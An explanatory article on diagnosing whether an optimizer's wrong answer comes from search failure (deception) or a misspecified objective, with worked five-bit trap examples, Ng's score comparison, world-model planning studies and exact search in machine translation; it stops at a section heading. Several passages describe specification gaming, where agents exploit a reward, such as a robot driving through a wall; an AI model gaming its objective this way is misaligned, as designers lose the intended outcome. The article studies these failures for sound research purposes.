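# Deceptive or misspecified objective: how to tell why a search went wrong

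## Two reasons a search returns the wrong solution

A search algorithm tries candidate solutions, scores each one and builds on those that score well. Its designers choose how to score solutions, hoping that the high-scoring ones will be ones they want. Sometimes the search returns a solution they reject, which can happen for two reasons. Either the intended solution scores higher but the search did not find it, or the rejected solution scores at least as high, so returning it was not a failure of the search.

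The best-known way to miss a higher-scoring solution is *deception*, in which improvements in the score lead the search away from that solution. The term describes how scores are distributed over the candidates, not lying, and researchers on evolutionary algorithms have used it this way since the 1980s. A score is *misspecified* if it rates an unwanted solution at least as high as the wanted one.

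The score is called a fitness function in evolutionary computation, a reward function in reinforcement learning, and a test suite when the candidates are computer programs. We call all of these the stated objective, or J.

### Proposing, scoring and keeping

Evolutionary algorithms work much like animal breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, gives the example of a legged robot. Each candidate is a set of instructions for moving the legs, and the fitness function measures how far the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm copies the candidates that made the robot walk farthest, changes the copies at random, and scores them. The simplest such algorithm keeps just one candidate. It starts with a random one, makes a mutated child, and replaces the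 parent only if the child scores higher. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (He, Chen and Yao, 2012) analyzes this algorithm mathematically. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a whole population and adds crossover, which exchanges stretches of two parents to produce two offspring.

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which one choice leads on to another, such as playing a video game. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, an agent in state s picks an action a by a rule called its policy, π, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the value of taking that action in that state. The goal is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

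J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The candidates here are policies. A typical learner tries actions, some at random, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that brought more reward more likely.

Either kind of search moves across a *fitness landscape*. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines one by the set of all candidates, the function that scores them, and a neighborhood, meaning the candidates within one small change of a given candidate. If height stands for score, the search tends to move uphill. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) formally defines a *local optimum* as a candidate that scores at least as high as all its neighbors, which includes the best candidate of all. In ordinary use, the term means a peak with a higher one somewhere else, and this is the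 sense that matters for deception.

Steepest-ascent hill climbing, described in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993), is the simplest uphill search. It starts with a random string of bits and scores every string that differs from it in exactly one bit. If the best of these beats the current string, the search moves to it and repeats the scoring from there. Otherwise, it stops.

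### A trap of five bits

Suppose the candidates are the 32 strings of five bits and the designers want 11111. Write u for the number of ones in a string, and let the objective be

J = 4 − u if u is 4 or less, and J = 5 if u = 5.

In the five-bit trap function, a standard test for evolutionary algorithms, 00000 scores 4 and each added 1 lowers the score by one, so a string with four 1s scores 0. But 11111 scores 5. *iBOA* (2008) is one of many papers that chain copies of this function into longer strings.

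A hill climber starting at 01101 has a score of 1. Adding a one would lower the score to 0 and removing a one would raise it to 2, so the climber removes a one. It removes two more and reaches 00000, which scores 4. The climb ends there because every neighbor scores 3. The climber ends at 00000 from every start with three ones or fewer, which is 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 of the 32 possible starts. The other six are 11111 and its five neighbors.

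Goldberg named functions of this kind "deceptive" in 1987, with genetic algorithms in mind. According to the *building blocks hypothesis*, a genetic algorithm first finds short patterns that do well on average, then joins them by crossover into longer ones. As Lehman and Stanley summarize his original definition in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a problem is deceptive if combining its lower-order building blocks does not lead to the global optimum. The trap meets this definition for blocks of every size. Each average below covers all strings that share the given block, and an asterisk marks a bit that can take either value.

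| Size of block | Average J with zeros | Average J with ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0\*\*\*\*: 2.00 | 1\*\*\*\*: 1.38 |
| 2 | 00\*\*\*: 2.50 | 11\*\*\*: 1.25 |
| 3 | 000\*\*: 3.00 | 111\*\*: 1.50 |
| 4 | 0000\*: 3.50 | 1111\*: 2.50 |
| 5 | 00000: 4.00 | 11111: 5.00 |

Blocks that mix zeros and ones also score lower than all-zero blocks. Only a block of all ones scores higher, and few of these remain in the population because selection has favored zeros all along. Pelikan and Sastry (2004), in *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, note that on a related function with four-bit blocks, most crossover operators need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the length of the bit string, which is as bad as blind search.

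The example is a trap only if 11111 scores between 4 and 7. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) states the conditions formally. Its "primary optimality condition" requires the global optimum to score higher than the string that the blocks lead to, so 11111 must score more than 4. A second condition sets the upper limit. The block 1111\* must average less than 0000\*, which averages 3.5. Because 11110 scores 0, 1111\* averages half the score of 11111, so 11111 must score less than 7.

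That upper limit doesn't affect a hill climber. If 11111 is worth 100, blocks of ones win at every size and the function is no longer deceptive in Goldberg's sense, but the climber still finishes at 00000 from the same 26 starts because it only looks one bit ahead. So whether an objective misleads a search depends partly on how the search moves. Forrest and Mitchell make this point when they call deception a property of a problem's representation rather than of the problem itself. He et al. go further and show that the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another.

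### An objective that points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley wanted a definition of deception that did not depend on building blocks. In their practical definition, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time. They add that a deceptive objective function misleads search by "actively pointing the wrong way". Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step back.

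*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from reinforcement learning. A household robot has to reach a coffee machine, and its designers reward it for reducing the straight-line distance to the machine. If a dead end lies in that direction, the robot drives in and stays, because every way out increases the distance. The objective correctly ranks reaching the machine above staying in the dead end, but following it step by step traps the robot before it gets there.

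The two halves of Lehman and Stanley's account do not cover quite the same cases, because an algorithm may run out of time for reasons other than a misleading objective. A wider term, *search failure*, is useful for any case in which the search missed a solution that scores higher on its own objective than the one it returned. Deception is one cause, and a flat objective is another. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a shelf, with a reward only for complete success. Until the arm succeeded, the reward gave no guidance, misleading or otherwise, and a standard learning algorithm went through a billion frames without earning it once.

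Forrest and Mitchell studied a family of functions on which a genetic algorithm did unexpectedly badly. In 20 runs on 32-bit strings, it never found the optimum, and its best strings averaged 88% of the top score. They traced the failure mainly to terms in the function that shared many bits, rather than to deception, the popular explanation at the time. Satisfying one term often meant spoiling another, and the population soon settled on a single compromise. They also pointed out that genetic algorithms solve some deceptive problems easily. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of deception, even when we know a better-scoring solution exists.

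### The same failure from a misspecified objective

Now change one number. Let 11111 score 3.5 instead of 5, and leave the other 31 strings alone. The designers still want 11111.

The hill climber behaves exactly as before. A string with four ones still scores 0, its best neighbor is still 11111, and 11111 still beats all its neighbors. From the other 26 starts, the climber still removes ones one at a time and stops at 00000. An observer who saw only the starts and finishes could not tell which of the two objectives the climber was using.

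Under the trap, which is deceptive, 00000 is a local optimum that scores 4, while the intended solution scores 5. The altered objective is misspecified. Under it, 00000 scores highest, with 4 against 3.5 for the intended solution, so even a search that scored all 32 strings would return 00000. The altered objective also fails Deb and colleagues' optimality condition, so it isn't deceptive on Goldberg's account either. Lehman and Stanley's practical definition is less helpful because "the desired objective" could mean the highest-scoring string, which would exclude the altered version, or the string the designers wanted, which would include it.

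The term "misspecified" is common in both fields. Lehman and colleagues use "misspecified fitness functions" for cases that reveal a gap between what an experimenter is asking of evolution and what the experimenter thinks they are asking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the title phrase as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to misspecification of the task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. A sharper criterion helps tell the two failures apart. An objective is misspecified if it scores some unwanted solution at least as high as the intended one. A tie is enough because the score then doesn't favor the intended solution.

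The objective can be at fault in deception as well as in misspecification. Lehman and Stanley argue that when a search fails, the problem may be the pursuit of the objective itself rather than the algorithm, and they offer their robot maze experiments as evidence. They have a point, since someone chose to measure distance to the coffee machine in a straight line, and a better measure would have kept the robot out of the dead end. But finding fault with the objective doesn't show whether it was deceptive or misspecified. That depends on whether the objective ranks the solution the search returned above or below the one that was wanted.

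### Four combinations

An objective may or may not rank the intended solution highest, and a search may or may not find the solution its objective ranks highest. The two five-bit functions provide examples of all four combinations.

| | Search reaches the highest score | Search falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective ranks the intended solution highest** (11111 scores 5) | Intended solution: 11111, from 6 starts | Search failure, here through deception: 00000, from 26 starts |
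| **Objective ranks an unwanted solution highest** (11111 scores 3.5) | Misspecification exposed: 00000, from 26 starts | Intended solution by luck: 11111, from 6 starts |

In the bottom right corner, the objective is wrong and the search is poor, but the designers get what they wanted because the climber got stuck on 11111 before it could find the higher score at 00000. They would have no reason to suspect the objective. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same thing in reinforcement learning, where a very good algorithm given a slightly misspecified objective may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designers meant. A weak search under a wrong objective can also stop at a third solution that nobody wanted and that does not score well.

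### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The two failures call for opposite treatment, because a stronger search can cure deception but make misspecification worse. Suppose the hill climber can also flip all five bits at once. Under the trap, it can now step from 00000 straight to 11111 and gain a point, so all 32 starts end at the intended solution. Under the altered objective, the same move takes it from 11111 to 00000, so the six starts that used to reach the intended solution now end at the wrong one too.

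On real problems, changing how a search explores can greatly improve its results, even when the objective stays the same. In the Atari game Pitfall, earlier learning algorithms had scored no points under the field's standard test conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues kept the game's score as the objective and changed the way of exploring. Their method, Go-Explore, stores promising states it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores onward from there. It averaged 6,954 points, against 6,463 for an average human player. The scoring rule therefore didn't need repair, even though earlier algorithms had scored zero.

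When a search gets nowhere, designers often add a *shaping reward*, which is extra reward for partial progress toward the goal. Krakovna and colleagues warn that poorly designed shaping can change which policy scores highest, and Ecoffet and colleagues call attempts to define a denser reward a common cause of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. If their robot were rewarded for getting nearer to the coffee machine, for example, it might knock over the furniture or drive through a wall. Designers who mistake a search failure for a bad objective can therefore replace a good objective with a bad one. If they make the opposite mistake and add computing power when the objective already favors the wrong solution, the search will find that solution more reliably.

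## Comparing the scores of the unwanted and the intended solution

Under the trap function, 11111 scored higher than 00000, and under the altered version it scored lower. That one comparison told deception and misspecification apart. It also works on real problems, if somebody can produce an example of what the designers wanted. The *score comparison* has four steps:

1. Keep the objective exactly as the search used it, with all its shaping rewards, penalties and time limits.
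2. Obtain a *reference solution*, which is a concrete example of an intended solution, such as a recording of a person doing the task.
3. Compute J for the reference and for the solution the search returned.
4. If the reference scores higher, the search failed. If it scores the same or lower, the objective is at fault.

The two scores don't show whether deception caused a search failure.

The first step needs numbers that published work often leaves out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed reward functions from research on self-driving cars. Of the eight papers with shaping rewards that it examined closely, only three reported the total reward that the trained policies earned. The others gave different measures of performance, so a reader can't tell how much poor learning and how much the reward contributed to frequent collisions.

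The second step usually takes the most work. A reference can come from a human expert, a hand-written program or a different algorithm. Knox and colleagues suggest making one from the bad run itself. The designers change the recorded behavior just enough to remove the unwanted part, then estimate what the edited run would have scored. If the original run scores higher, the objective probably rewards the unwanted part.

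### The Optimization Verification test

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineering teams, calls the comparison the Optimization Verification test. His first example is a speech recognition system that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The system scores a sentence by its estimated probability given the recording. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^N possible sentences of N words, too many to score, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only the few best candidates as it goes. Either beam search dropped the correct sentence even though it would have scored higher, or the scores were wrong. To find out which, the engineers score both sentences. If the correct one scores higher, they should improve the search, for instance by keeping more candidates. If it scores lower or the two tie, they should improve the scoring.

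His second example comes from reinforcement learning. A team wants a computer to land a helicopter with its engine off, a maneuver called autorotation that human pilots practice for emergencies. The team writes a reward function R that gives each flight path T a score. A crash might score −1,000, and a safe landing gets a positive score that depends on how bumpy it was, how close it came to the target and how rough the ride down was. After training, the computer's landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. The team records the pilot's flight, T_human, and the computer's flight, T_out, and checks whether

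R(T_human) > R(T_out).

If the pilot's flight scores higher than the learned one, the reward function ranks the two correctly, and the learning algorithm has failed to find a flight as good as the pilot's. If the learned flight scores at least as high despite its worse landing, the team should change how the reward function weighs bumpiness against accuracy and the other criteria.

One failure may be unusual, so Ng advises running the test on every error in a development set (examples that engineers set aside for checking their system) and counting how many come from the scoring and how many from the search. If 95% come from the scoring, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors. Without such a count, he warns, some researchers will work on the search and others on the scoring, more or less at random.

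Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, did this count for a neural network that solves integrals. The network gives every possible answer a probability, and beam search looks for the most probable one. In 91.6% of the failures on a standard set of problems, the correct integral had a lower probability than the network's first answer, so perfect search would not have helped. The researchers then let the network give ten answers and counted a problem as solved if any was right. In 65.2% of the remaining failures, the correct integral had a lower probability than all ten.

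They also found that more search can hide a fault in the scoring. On one family of simple problems, raising the number of answers from 1 to 500 cut failures from roughly 30% to 3%. But the network often still scored a wrong answer highest and ranked the correct one near the bottom of the list (the last answer's probability averaged about 0.0000035, against about 0.92 for the first). These cases counted as successes only because a separate program checked all 500 answers by differentiating them.

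### Why the reference need not be the best solution

Ng's human pilot is good but not perfect, which is enough for this test. The designers only have to be right that the reference is better than the solution the search returned. If the reference scores higher, the search fell short, because it was supposed to maximize J and a solution with a higher J exists. If the reference scores the same or lower, the objective has misranked at least this pair, because the better solution should score higher. Neither conclusion changes if some other solution is better than the reference or scores higher.

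The reference can therefore come from a rival algorithm with faults of its own. Ng's lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* describe a spam filter built with logistic regression that misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. The engineers prefer the second result because losing real mail is worse than letting spam through, but they want to keep logistic regression because it takes less computation. So they score the support vector machine's parameters on the objective that logistic regression was maximizing. If these parameters score higher, the optimizer hasn't maximized the objective, and the engineers can run it longer or use a better one. If they score the same or lower, the objective itself is wrong.

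### Search failures and scoring failures in robot planning

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of the score comparison so far. It studies planners that control simulated robots using a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a series of actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. Each candidate's cost is the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal, measured in the network's internal description of images. A lower cost is better, so the cost is J with its sign reversed.

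On most tasks the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the ten with the lowest cost, samples 300 more around those, and continues for 30 rounds. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, scores 9,000 candidates per plan. For each task, Jia and colleagues had a known solution, usually the actions of a demonstration whose final frame served as the goal. They call a failed plan a *search failure* if the known solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner evaluated, and a *scoring failure* otherwise. This test is stricter than Ng's, which compares the known solution only with the candidate the search returned, but the two tests gave the same labels where the researchers compared them.

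The experiments used three world models in four simulated environments. In PushT, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block to a given position. In Wall, a dot has to get through the only door in a wall. In Metaworld, a robot arm does tasks such as opening a door or a faucet, and in RoboCasa, it reaches for and picks up a bottle in a kitchen.

| Environment | World model | Failed plans | Search failures |
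|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| PushT, official episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

On the PushT development tasks, Jia and colleagues also checked the labels by running 900 of the 9,000 candidates for each task, all the ones they had stored, in the simulator. In 17 of the 20 failures, none of the 900 worked, so rescoring them could not have helped. In the other three, at least one would have worked, but the cost did not rank it first. The score comparison had labeled the same three as scoring failures.

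In Wall, the planner often stayed on the wrong side, although a scripted path through the door had a lower cost in 19 of the 25 failures. This resembles the coffee robot in its dead end. But the label doesn't show whether the cost steered the planner away from the door or the planner never sampled a path through it.

#### A sound cost and bad predictions

Metaworld had no search failures, so Jia and colleagues checked whether distance to the goal picture was the wrong cost to use. They carried out the plans in the simulator and applied the same cost to the resulting pictures instead of the predicted ones. They report how well the cost separates successes from failures as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted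 outcomes.

The distance measure was sound, but the model's predictions were wrong. In one task, the model predicted that the planner's actions would swing a door open, but the door stayed half shut. The known solution's real cost was zero, yet the model's median predicted cost for it was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the planner's choices. When a planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of thousands, and the predictions contain errors, it tends to pick one whose error makes it look too good. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

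The planner's score was therefore misspecified, since it ranked failed plans ahead of a successful one. But the distance measure was not at fault, so replacing it would have been the wrong repair. Many objectives combine a measure of success with a prediction or estimate that feeds into it. When such an objective ranks a failure above a success, a second comparison, using real outcomes, is needed to find out which of the two parts is wrong.

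#### More search and worse models

If the labels are right, more search should help on PushT and help little on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues compared the usual planner with one that sampled four times as many candidates. On PushT, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96, and JEPA-WM's rose from 68 to 70. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43, while JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, a gain that could be chance.

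Success counts are coarse, so they also asked whether a drop in predicted cost came with a drop in real cost. Before measuring any real costs for the larger search, they predicted that the correlation between the two changes would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. The prediction held for both models. On PushT the correlation was 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM, and on Metaworld it was close to zero for both (−0.10 and −0.02). The difference between the environments is clear only for DINO-WM. On Metaworld, even a smaller search of 450 candidates included some that the model ranked above the known solution.

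The environments differ in many ways besides prediction quality, so Jia and colleagues kept PushT, its tasks and its planner the same and made only the world model worse, by *quantizing* it (storing its numbers with fewer bits). They counted the labels on 32 development tasks and then tried two remedies on 96 new ones. The first, a warm start, begins the search from recorded demonstrations and uses the model to choose among the results. The second performs the average of the 30 most relevant demonstrations without using the model, and it solved 53 of the 96 tasks.

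| Precision | Scoring failures, DINO-WM | Scoring failures, JEPA-WM | Solved by warm start, DINO-WM | Solved by warm start, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

As the model got worse, search failures gave way to scoring failures, and the warm start, which relies on the model, went from much better than averaging to useless. These changes happened at different points. With DINO-WM at 6 bits, most failures were already scoring failures, but the warm start still did about as well as averaging. The label applies only to failures, while a warm start also still solves most of the tasks that the planner was already solving.

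#### How much the diagnosis was worth

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen the remedies without the labels. In every setting, comparing success rates on a few development tasks picked the same remedy as a rule based on the labels. Choosing a remedy for each failure by its label repaired 277 of 446 failures on the new PushT tasks, slightly fewer than the 287 repaired by choosing one remedy per setting. The labels also didn't show which individual failures a larger search would repair. On the official PushT episodes, the fourfold search repaired 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, about the same share of each, though ten is a small sample.

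They conclude that the diagnosis explains why a remedy works but is no better than trying both remedies as a way to choose one. That seems fair for their planners, since trying both took little time. Ng had in mind teams that might spend months on the wrong half of a system, and a test that needs only two scores is more useful to such teams.

### Four ways the comparison can mislead

**A weak reference can make a sound objective look wrong.** Suppose the coffee robot earns 100 points for reaching the machine and loses one point for every second it drives. The search returns a robot that never moves and scores 0. As a reference, somebody steers the robot by remote control, bumps into chairs and arrives after 130 seconds with −30 points. The reference scores lower than the motionless robot, so the test result suggests that the objective is wrong. But a competent driver would need 40 seconds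 and score 60. If the designers prefer slow coffee to none, the objective does wrongly rank the clumsy trip below standing still. Even so, it gives its highest scores to robots that fetch coffee quickly, and a better search would find one.

If even a clumsy reference outscores the returned solution, the search certainly missed something. A lower score for the reference is weaker evidence, so it is worth repeating the test with better references before anyone rewrites the objective. Jia and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each known solution in PushT, kept the 34 to 60 that still worked and used each as a reference. In all 20 failures, most of these references led to the original label. Single references were less reliable, and on average about one in nine would have caused a search failure to be labelled a scoring failure.

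**The search may be unable to produce the reference solution.** In Metaworld's official version, the goal lies 100 time steps ahead, but the planner plans only 30. None of its plans can reach the goal, so a plan's score is weak evidence of whether it leads there. Jia and colleagues scored the first 30 steps of an expert's solution in 44 such failures, and those steps never beat the planner's candidates. They concluded that a diagnosis needs tasks whose solution the planner can represent, and they cut the demonstrations into shorter tasks. An unreachable reference can also score better than anything the search can find. A helicopter pilot who sees a gust coming may outscore every controller that lacks the sensor to detect it. The test would then point to the learning algorithm, although no amount of training could make up for the missing sensor.

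**Noise can reverse a narrow result.** In reinforcement learning, J is an average over many possible runs, and designers estimate it from a limited number. Suppose a pilot averages 52 points over 20 landings and the computer averages 50 over another 20, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference is √(10²/20 + 10²/20), or about 3.2 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than this, so it could easily change sign if each flew another 20 landings.

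More candidates make the problem worse when the score contains errors, because one of them is likely to look much better than it is. Jia and colleagues work out how large a margin is safe. Let Δ be the amount by which the known solution is really better than every candidate, σ the size of the errors that differ between candidates, and N the number of candidates. If the errors are independent of the real costs, the known solution comes out ahead with probability at least 1 − δ once

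Δ ≥ σ √(8 log(2(N + 1)/δ)).

For 9,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the true gap must be about ten times σ. This is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller gaps are often enough. The formula also assumes that the candidates were fixed in advance, whereas a real planner searches for low costs and therefore favors candidates whose errors make their costs look lower.

**If the reference scores higher, the objective didn't cause this failure, but it may still be misspecified.** Suppose that in the five-bit trap, where 11111 scores 5 and 00000 scores 4, the designers have overlooked a string they would reject, 10101, which scores 6. The hill climber still gets stuck at 00000. The reference, 11111, beats it by 5 to 4, so the designers correctly conclude that the search failed. But if they respond by scoring all 32 strings, the search will return 10101. The objective was already misspecified, but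 the first search was too weak to reveal it. The designers therefore have to repeat the comparison on the new result each time they improve the search.

### Ranking several outcomes

Sometimes there is no single reference to score. A driving policy, for example, may be good or bad in many ways, and no single recording represents good driving. But people can often say which of two outcomes is better, then check whether the objective gives that outcome the better score. This requires no training, so weaknesses of the learning algorithm can't affect the result.

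Knox and colleagues wrote eight such sanity checks for reward functions. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. Of ten papers they studied in detail, nine gave enough information to compute both scores, and the crash scored higher in seven of these. The penalty for crashing didn't cancel the reward the car had earned for its progress.

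The other two reward functions passed, but the order of the outcomes doesn't show how much risk an objective tolerates. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third outcome, a successful trip, and looked for the point of indifference. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose arriving is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. These scores rank the outcomes correctly, but the equation gives p = 5/6, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometers and the crash comes halfway, the break-even rate is one crash per 55 kilometers.

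Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would give driving a higher score than parking at 2,000 times that rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Such lenient penalties can help the search. If each crash loses a lot of points, a learner that still drives badly may get stuck in the local optimum of not moving. But lowering the penalty to get it moving fixes a search failure by misspecifying the objective. Knox and colleagues propose keeping the true penalty in the objective and helping the search in other ways. The learner could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

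#### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With more than a few outcomes, a single number for the overall agreement is useful. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or recorded runs, with the ranking that a reward function gives them. It is an application of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

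σ_TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ those tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their worked example uses the same three scores as above and adds a fourth option, a policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

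Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under some changes that leave the task unchanged, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The runs need to be varied, because a reward function can rank one kind of behavior correctly and another kind badly. In a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 runs agreed closely with those from 1,200.

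They then asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid world. The participants picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% of the time when they had the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they also had a plot of the rankings. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the plot added. However, the conditions favored the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the policies and so contained no human error. The researchers warn that unreliable preferences would make the coefficient misleading.

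A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgments from a person who compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of the game's reward function, six with the coefficient on screen and five without. Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group's. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

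The number of comparisons also matters. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether a reward function's coefficient predicts how much people or other judges will like the driver it trains in the racing game. The prediction was reliable only above a certain number of recorded preferences. The full set had 400 preferences, while the design experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds.

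The coefficient counts all pairs equally, which is a more basic limitation when telling a search failure from a bad objective. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because the coefficient takes in every run instead of only the highest-scoring ones. A search, however, looks for the highest-scoring solution. Twelve runs form 66 pairs. If a reward function orders 65 of them correctly and its only error is ranking an exploit above the best intended solution, the coefficient is 0.97, but a strong search will still return the exploit. If nobody has discovered the exploit yet, it isn't among the 12 runs, and the coefficient can be 1.

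A low coefficient is just as hard to interpret. Consider six five-bit strings, with zero to five ones, and suppose the designers prefer more ones to fewer. The trap function ranks only the five pairs that include 11111 correctly and the other ten incorrectly, which gives a coefficient of −0.33. The altered version, in which 11111 scores 3.5, also ranks 11111 below 00000, which lowers the coefficient to −0.47. Both coefficients are low, and they differ only because of that pair, which is the one pair the score comparison uses.

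## Searching harder and watching which way the result moves

The score comparison needs a reference solution. When nobody can supply one, the designers can use the old result as the reference. They keep the objective the same, run a stronger search, and measure how the stated score and the real quality change. If the objective is sound and the first search missed its optimum, both should rise. If the objective is misspecified, the stated score should rise while quality falls. On the five-bit functions, an exhaustive search of all 32 strings returns 11111 in the deceptive version and 00000 in the misspecified one.

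### Exact search in machine translation

The clearest demonstration dates from 2019. A neural machine translation (NMT) model writes a translation y of a sentence x one word at a time and gives each word a probability. The stated objective is the sum of their logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Systems usually used beam search to look for the highest-scoring translation, and researchers had noticed that very wide beams often made translations worse. But nobody knew how often beam search missed the highest-scoring translation, because there were too many possible translations to score them all.

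Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the model's highest-scoring translation without scoring every possible one. Their program first runs beam search and takes the score of its translation, say −9, as the score to beat. It then builds translations word by word, following each branch to its end before trying the next. Every added word lowers the total, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. So if the first three words already score −9.5, the program drops every translation that begins with them. When it completes a translation that beats the current score, that translation's score becomes the new one to beat. The last translation to set the score to beat has the highest score of all.

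They ran this exact search on the 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German news test. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a machine's translations from 0 to 100 by counting the words and phrases they share with human ones. A search error is a sentence for which a search missed the translation with the highest model score.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
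| Greedy (one candidate) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (ten candidates) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Increasing the beam size from one to ten reduced search errors and improved the translations slightly, but eliminating the remaining search errors made them much worse. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so these sentences account for about nine in ten of its search errors.

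The search errors were hiding a fault in the objective. Beam search was missing higher-scoring translations, just as the hill climber got stuck on 11111 when 00000 scored higher. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed just the right amount of search error to work, which they found highly unsatisfactory.

Only exact search showed the full scale of the problem. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 candidates took ten times as long and cut search errors only from 57.7% to 53.6%. BLEU did fall with large beams, because the translations became too short. Three other model designs also gave their highest score to the empty translation, for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

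Stahlberg and Byrne then used exact search to locate the fault. On a subset of the sentences, they allowed only translations as long as the human one, and exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Searching harder therefore did no harm among translations of the right length, and the objective was unreliable mainly for comparing translations of different lengths. Banning the very shortest translations was not enough, because many results were then only 30% to 50% as long as the original sentence. Dividing each score by the length of the translation, a common remedy, brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search still reached only 36.4 BLEU.

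### Why an empty translation can score highest

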